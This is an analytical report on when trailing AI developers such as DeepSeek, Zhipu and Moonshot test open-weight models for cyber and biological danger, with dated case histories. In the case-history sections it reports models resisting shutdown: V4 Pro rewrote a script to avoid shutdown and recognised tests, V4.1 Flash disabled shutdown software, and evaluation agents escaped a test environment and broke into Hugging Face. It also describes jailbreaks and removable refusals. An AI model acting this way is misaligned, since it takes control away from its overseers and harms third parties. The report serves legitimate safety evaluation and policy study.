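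Moonshot had announced in October that it had reduced the model's offensive cyber ability (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The version AISI tested had those curbs and refused none of the tasks. By the end of the predicted window, then, a trailing developer's model was clearly past the level at which OpenAI had first applied its cyber safeguards.

### Does a cyber result say anything about biology?

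AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success on the ranges doesn't show that it can help with a biological weapon, nor do Kimi K3's failures at code execution show that it was harmless in biology, where its general scientific knowledge may matter more.

The Decoder attributes Kimi K3's weakness in cyber to Anthropic's filters, which it says kept advanced hacking out of the answers the model learned from. A model trained on Claude's answers might have a similar gap in biology, because Anthropic has also blocked a narrow class of weapons-related answers since it released Opus 4. But a lot of useful biology falls outside that class, and the explanation depends on the accusation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, which may not be true.

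### Refusals and test settings

The tests probably somewhat underestimate what an attacker could do with open models. CAISI and AISI switched off the outer safety filters of the leading American models but generally ran the open models as released. CAISI did not test any version with the built-in refusals removed, although anyone who downloads the weights can remove them.

Refusals had little effect on the cyber scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got round this by asking again. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests that CAISI tried, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks that involved the same kind of work without a stated harmful purpose. Refusals may matter more in biology, because a model that declines to discuss pathogens will score as if it knew little about them.

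*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that testers should judge an open model by what a well-resourced user could get it to do after further training. By that standard, an open model crosses a threshold at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one. The calculated dates would then be too late for DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot, though nobody has established by how many months.

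Smaller choices affect the scores too. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint one published six days later. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited UK AISI and CAISI to a few tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. These differences matter a great deal in judging whether GLM-5.2 was just above or just below GPT-5.3-Codex, but they matter little when a follower has half the leader's score.

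Outside tests also tend to come too late to replace a developer's own, because a developer cannot recall a model once its weights are released. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after Zhipu released the weights, and AISI published its results on Kimi K3.1 Pro a month after the weights came out. Kimi K3 was an exception, with the first results appearing on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

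### Moving the threshold

A bigger uncertainty is where the danger threshold lies. No score corresponds exactly to "meaningful help to a novice", so a leader's rating is a judgement, and both leaders chose to be cautious. If their ratings were six months early in biology, the followers would have crossed the threshold between March and September 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 would then have come out inside the window instead of after it. Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have come out after it.

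This uncertainty gives trailing developers more time before their models become dangerous, but much less time before they need to test them. During this period of uncertainty, a developer doesn't know whether its model has crossed the danger threshold, and the cheapest way to find out is to run biology benchmarks that others have built.

### When lower need could justify little testing

For a developer four to eight months behind, the calculation and the tests support roughly these dates:

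| Danger | Lower need is a good reason | Doubtful without the developer's own results | Not a good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Before September 2025 | September 2025 to March 2026 | After March 2026 |
| Cyber | Before June 2026 | June to October 2026 | After October 2026 |
| Automated AI research | Until at least June 2026 | Later dates | No date established |

The cyber row has the best support, because several institutes measured the relevant ability directly. The biology row rests mainly on general ability and the leaders' caution. The last row follows from OpenAI's judgement in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex did not reach High for AI self-improvement. If a leader had not reached that level by then, a follower at least four months behind it would not have reached it before June. Shanghai AI Laboratory also found no model past its early-warning level for uncontrolled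 AI research in July 2025.

Given these dates, lower need explains some of the missing tests in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index better than others. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and reported neither biology nor cyber tests for it. Lower need could reasonably explain the missing cyber tests, since the cyber window had not opened, but it is a poor explanation for the missing biology tests because the biology window had already closed. Zhipu's GLM-5, from February 2026, falls within the biology window, so its case is uncertain. Mistral has the best case of the three for lower need, since even in biology its predicted crossing was still several months away when it released Medium 3.5.

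## Case histories of developers that closed the gap

If trailing developers test little because their models are behind, they should test more as they catch up. Following one company over time also holds its country and founders fixed, unlike a comparison between companies. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot are good cases because each came close to the frontier on some measure between January 2025 and October 2026, and each had released models without reporting dangerous-capability tests.

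All three narrowed the gap by further training an existing model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. This is faster than building a new model from scratch, so a developer's need for testing can change within months.

### How R1 caught up

DeepSeek began with V3, its model from December 2024, and set it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. In simplified form, each answer earned a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, and training made the answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

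advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards whatever reasoning produced the rare right answers, and nobody has to write a solution for it to imitate.

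DeepSeek trained an experimental version of R1, R1-Zero, only with reinforcement learning, and its score on a mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to over 70%. To make R1 itself, DeepSeek added worked examples and a final round of training that also rewarded harmless answers. R1 scored 79.8% on the contest, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1.

R1's lag depends on which OpenAI model it is measured from. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, but was only 34 days behind the frontier by Epoch AI's scores. In the informal analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap between open and closed models was narrower around R1's release than at any other time covered. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) identified Moonshot's new reasoning model as another competitor to o1 in January 2025.

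DeepSeek had nearly caught up by any of these measures, but it still reported no dangerous-capability tests. The Future of Life Institute entered "None" for R1 under biology, cyber, AI research and scheming. DeepSeek had trained the model to give harmless answers, but it published nothing about what R1 could do for someone who got past that training.

### Whether o1's results were enough

A defender of DeepSeek could point to the tests that OpenAI had already run. OpenAI published its o1 system card on 5 December 2024, more than six weeks before R1's release. It rated o1 "medium" for chemical and biological risks and "low" for cyber. OpenAI had tested versions with and without safety training, so its results gave some evidence about a model whose users could remove the safeguards.

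DeepSeek also knew roughly how R1 compared with o1 in science. Its technical report lists both models' scores on GPQA's science questions, 71.5% for R1 and 75.7% for o1.

Relying on o1's results would have been reasonable for cyber, where OpenAI's rating left a wide margin. In biology it would have been riskier, because GPQA has few questions on the laboratory problems someone making a pathogen would face.

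DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1, which beat Claude Opus 4 on GPQA, came out within days of Anthropic's announcement of extra safeguards for Opus 4. DeepSeek could hardly have taken the announcement into account in that update, but it had months to do so before its next models.

DeepSeek's R1 is a poor test of whether catching up leads developers to test for catastrophic risks. It came close to the frontier when the leading developers still placed their own models below the danger thresholds, so being close behind gave DeepSeek little extra reason to look for dangerous capabilities.

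### What outsiders learned about R1

In February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the ChinaTalk podcast that a DeepSeek model had done worse than any other model Anthropic had tested on whether it would generate rare information about biological weapons. He said the model had no blocks against producing such information, but that he did not think DeepSeek's models were dangerous in this way yet.

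Amodei did not name the model or publish the test, and he runs a competitor that was then arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. His account also does not separate the model's willingness to help from its ability to do so. His view that the danger had not yet arrived is consistent with OpenAI's "medium" rating for o1.

According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, the US government's AI testing centre also examined R1, within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leadership could not decide what to do with them. The former official wants the United States to "degrade China's AI developers", but the account mainly embarrasses Washington.

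The testing centre, now called CAISI, had published an analysis of DeepSeek by 1 October 2025, when Whitford (2025) reported on it in *DeepSeek has seen global surge despite model risks, US CAISI analysis says*. Whitford's summary mentions security vulnerabilities and alignment with Communist Party messaging. A government had thus shown that R1 could be tested in a week, but neither the public nor DeepSeek could learn from the result for more than eight months.

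DeepSeek published its own safety material in September 2025, when *Nature* printed a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. According to *Nature*'s news coverage, the team added detail on safety in response to reviewers' comments. The paper gave R1's results on public tests of harmful requests, discrimination and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). It rated the model's safety without DeepSeek's filters as moderate, similar to that of an early version of GPT-4o, and its safety with the filters as better. It also warned that a jailbroken R1 could give more workable plans for making explosives than a weaker model would.

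These tests measure R1's willingness to help, not whether it could help a novice make a pathogen or break into a network, so they don't address most of the "None" entries. They are still evidence that DeepSeek would publish safety results when someone with leverage, in this case a journal, asked for them. The request had nothing to do with R1's distance from the frontier.

In the same month, the South China Morning Post reported from unnamed sources that DeepSeek had also completed an evaluation of frontier risks. DIGITIMES relayed the story but could not give the evaluation's scope or date. It cited experts who thought that Chinese companies keep such work quiet because Beijing is wary of AI dangers, whereas American companies publish risk reports partly to help raise money. If the story is right, the public record understates what DeepSeek did, but it is still unclear whether the evaluation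 covered R1 before its release.

### DeepSeek after it fell behind again

DeepSeek reported no dangerous-capability tests for V4 in April 2026, when its lag had grown to about 260 days. Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published such tests in November in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and agreed not to review or veto the findings. Concordia tested an August version of V4 Pro for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, and loss of control, and compared it with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

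Concordia found V4 Pro less dangerous than the best open and closed models in all five areas. The model could still help people find and exploit software flaws, although it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks, and Concordia thought it might lower the knowledge needed for tasks such as working out why a laboratory experiment had failed. It rewrote a script to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without outside guardrails and 12% with them.

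Concordia tested the model through DeepSeek's API, as any customer could, and warned that it often seemed to recognise the shutdown tests as tests. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their prompts to its defences. Stan (2026) notes in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that the American research group FAR.AI had already found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle.

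In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) described 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's smaller V4.1 Flash model by Fangcun AI, a group with roots at Tsinghua University. Fangcun received no money or special access from DeepSeek. When warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when its instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

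On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek went further and published a 12-page summary of a risk policy. It divides models into three tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the tiers:

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
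|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, mitigations and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the red lines |

DeepSeek takes its "red lines", the levels of risk it treats as unacceptable, from a framework that Concordia wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from teams including management, safety, legal and product, according to Liu (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. DeepSeek also promised a model card with every general-purpose release, as Cheng (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

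Distance from the frontier is now part of DeepSeek's written policy, though it wasn't when the company released R1 or V4. The policy requires DeepSeek to test every model, including weaker ones, in all four areas with the outer guardrails off before releasing the weights. The model's distance from the frontier determines how hard the release is to approve. By that standard, the lack of published tests for V4 would have been a failure however far behind the model was.

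It is unclear whether the policy is in force. The Chinese news site Guancha found on 4 December that the file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. Its article, *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), describes the policy from copies that readers had saved. According to the article, the policy leaves the tiers to expert judgement, without fixed scores, and lets DeepSeek keep the L3 safety analysis private.

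| Date | Model or document | Distance from the frontier | Tests or commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | R1 | 34 to 130 days | No dangerous-capability tests reported |
| September 2025 | *Nature* paper on R1 | Not applicable | Refusals, discrimination and jailbreaks |
| April 2026 | V4 | About 260 days | No dangerous-capability tests reported |
| November 2026 | August version of V4 Pro | Behind open and closed leaders in all five areas | Tests in all five areas by Concordia |
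| December 2026 | Risk policy | Not applicable | Tests in four areas before each release of weights |

DeepSeek's published testing was least thorough when the company was closest to the frontier and most thorough when it was well behind, the opposite of what we would expect if lag alone determined testing. The absolute ability of its models fits this pattern better. DeepSeek was still late, because judging by the leaders' ratings, it needed its own biology tests by March 2026 at the latest, and Concordia's tests came out in November, three months after the release of the DeepSeek version they covered.

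### Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3

Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without reporting any cyber tests. In mid-August it announced GLM-5.3 with scores on three hacking benchmarks, and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls.

The two models share the same base, so the difference lies in their later training. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in a machine-learning newsletter, Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. AI agents built many of these workspaces, and a grading agent decided whether to reward each attempt. Some tasks rewarded the model for finding security flaws.

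| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, triggering known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench, progress towards full attacks on Chrome | 24.4% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, working attacks in two hours, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 216 |

These figures come from the model card for *GLM-5.3*, which calls the model's cyber ability "emergent". That is only partly accurate, since Axios reports that Zhipu specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities in controlled environments. But Zhipu apparently did not intend the model's skill at building attacks to grow even faster than its skill at finding vulnerabilities.

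Developers may not be able to infer a model's danger from their training plans. Zhipu knew the base model, chose the tasks and wanted better bug-finding, but the result still surprised it. A company that tested only when it trained a new base model would have missed the change.

Zhipu's two models also make a cleaner comparison than most, because its country and founders were the same in June and August and there is no sign that it gained new ties to the safety community in between. The big change was in its model's ability to attack software. On a combined index, GLM-5.3 was still about half a year behind the frontier in cyber, so, as with DeepSeek, the model's capability level explains the change in testing better than its lag does.

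The delay's effect on safety is harder to judge. Selected security partners had access to the model in controlled environments, but Zhipu was also selling access through its API and coding subscriptions. The delay therefore applied only to the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and that restriction has no end date. Zhipu acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people used the weights once they were public.

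Anyone can now download the weights. The model card gives the benchmark scores and the settings for each test, but not the findings from the two weeks of safety evaluation. Outsiders can see that Zhipu measured a dangerous ability and waited, but there is no record of whether any result could have led it to cancel the release.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in early 2026 without a safety evaluation, and outside researchers supplied one in April. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. According to CAISI, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations in tests by the British and American institutes.

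Moonshot itself measured the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in late October, and tried to reduce it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises the announcement's cybersecurity section. Moonshot had noticed that the ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily as this training grew, and it traced the rise to security-related text in the general data from an intermediate stage of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

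Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then ran an in-house test on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its own choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results for other open models as well:

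| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Few developers publish a comparison with and without a safety measure. This one shows that the measure had a modest effect. Further training would have added 57.2 points to K3's score, and the cuts removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth. Maier makes a similar criticism, pointing out that the released model is still much stronger at this than K3.

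A rough calculation suggests the cuts would slow an attacker only slightly. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the released model would succeed about 42% of the time on a single attempt, and the uncut version 54%. The released model would need a little over four attempts to match the uncut version's success rate over three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the released model may never solve some of them, so the cuts could matter more for the hardest targets.

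The percentages also depend heavily on the test. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but never achieved full code execution on any of the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench. A score of 81% on Moonshot's test therefore doesn't predict how often the model would succeed against a well-defended browser.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted by AsiaOne. It said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The British institute's later tests are consistent with this, since they put the model level with Claude Mythos 5, which was then about five months old.

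A developer far behind the frontier can follow the rule without testing anything, because there is no risk of overtaking the leaders. Once it comes close, it has to measure its model to know whether it is complying, so catching up did give Moonshot a reason to test. But the rule would also let Moonshot release ever more dangerous weights, as long as another developer had released something stronger three months earlier.

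DeepSeek's smaller model, V4.1 Flash, came out a week before K3.1 Pro and scored higher on Moonshot's own test. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have been the strongest open model in the table rather than the second strongest. An attacker who cared only about this kind of task could use V4.1 Flash instead. Under the policy that DeepSeek published in December, V4.1 Flash might well have needed a red-line analysis, since it scored far above Kimi K3, which was one of the strongest open models when V4.1 Flash came out.

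### Other reasons for the change

Cyber precautions appeared at Zhipu and Moonshot between August and October 2026, within the period when a developer four to eight months behind would be expected to reach the capability level at which the leaders' models first received a danger rating in cyber. We would expect this timing if a rising need led to testing. But following a company over time controls only for factors that stay constant, and much else changed in 2026.

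Pressure from Washington was strongest on Moonshot. In July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and it was also accused of training K3 on Claude's outputs. Just Security reports that the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions over such training. A hacking test would not rebut any of these charges, but Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering rules for open models, and a company that fears a ban on its weights has good reason to appear careful with them.

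Earlier American pressure had not had this effect. Zhipu was already on the US list of companies that face export restrictions when it released GLM-5.2 without cyber results. The first wave of foreign restrictions on DeepSeek concerned its handling of data. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea among the places that blocked the app or banned it from government devices for this reason. A company that wanted those bans lifted would work on privacy before testing for biological risks.

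It is harder to tell when, or whether, Beijing influenced the cuts. About a week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools for discovering vulnerabilities. The published draft can't have caused the cuts, because a week is too short to remove data from an intermediate stage of training, repeat the training and compare the results. Moonshot may have known earlier what regulators were planning, or it may have been reacting to the same worries.

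Public alarm had been growing since April, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. That alone was probably not enough to make Zhipu test for cyber risks, since it released GLM-5.2 two months later without doing so. Alarm had grown further by August, after the British and American institutes published their tests of Kimi K3 and OpenAI's own evaluation agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts most open models. But Zhipu's own model also became more capable between June and August, so it is impossible to separate the effect of that from the effect of the growing alarm.

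Zhipu also had a commercial interest in its models' hacking ability. On the day it announced GLM-5.3, it opened a website claiming that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Commercial interest can explain why Zhipu measured hacking ability, and perhaps why it gave security companies early access. It explains the delay in releasing the weights less naturally, and it doesn't fit Moonshot, which announced that it had made its product worse at a task that some customers pay for.

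The form of these measures shows copying. Zhipu gave selected security partners early access, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, but for a shorter time. DeepSeek's four risk areas closely match the four in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though the code covers radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones. Both lists include harmful manipulation, which is unusual because many American safety frameworks leave it out. DeepSeek also uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk".

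Europe may thus have influenced DeepSeek, directly or through Concordia, more than either superpower did. The European AI Office had chosen Concordia as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the requirements for external evaluators. Concordia also helped write the Chinese framework from which DeepSeek took its red lines. DeepSeek got much of its new approach to testing from AI safety specialists, so its increase in testing doesn't show what a company does without their help.

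Stan reports that Tencent, like DeepSeek, sought outside help that month, working with Fangcun and another safety firm, Alice, to test its Hy4 model before release. When several companies at different distances from the frontier start doing the same thing in the same month, a shared cause is a more likely explanation than each company's position. That cause could be new expectations among Chinese regulators, customers or journalists.

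No single explanation fits all three companies. For Zhipu, the jump in the model's ability is the most convincing, with commercial interest a strong second. Rising ability also seems to explain Moonshot's cuts, because the company says it saw the rise during training, but political pressure after July is nearly as plausible. Rising ability explains less of what DeepSeek did, since its models had been capable enough to need biology tests for months before Concordia published any.

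### Biology did not follow

If a rising need were the main cause, biology tests should have come before cyber tests, because followers needed them several months earlier, judging by the dates of the leaders' ratings.

The order was reversed at Zhipu and Moonshot. GLM-5.3's model card includes no biology tests, and Maier's summary of the K3.1 Pro announcement mentions none. Of the three companies, only DeepSeek has published results on biological risk, which Concordia produced in the same exercise as the cyber results.

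Zhipu can't easily argue that GLM-5.3 was weak in the relevant science. According to the newsletter article, the model scored 91.7% on GPQA, higher than Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 scored in CAISI's tests. The developers of those two models released them with extra safeguards against biological misuse. GPQA is a crude measure, and the testers were different, but the score gave Zhipu good reason to run a proper biology test.

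Zhipu and Moonshot may have tested for biological risks privately. Zhipu's two weeks of safety evaluation could have included some biology. Chinese companies tend to keep quiet about AI risks, which would explain why Zhipu published nothing about biology. But this secrecy would have to be selective, since both companies were open about hacking, which is also a sensitive subject for Beijing.

Several rival explanations account for the difference better than need does. Zhipu and Moonshot both noticed their models getting better at hacking during ordinary training, and the public alarm of 2026 was mostly about hacking. China's draft export controls on malware and vulnerability tools gave companies another reason to think about cyber risk. Developers would not notice a model getting better at troubleshooting virus cultures in the same way unless somebody asked it the right questions.

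DeepSeek's policy would require it to ask those questions before each release of weights, but the policy's tiers depend on comparisons with other companies' models. The strongest open models in biology may well come from Zhipu or Moonshot, and DeepSeek would have to measure those models itself. Finding that its own model was weaker would not show that the model was safe, because neither Zhipu nor Moonshot has published evidence that its models are safe.
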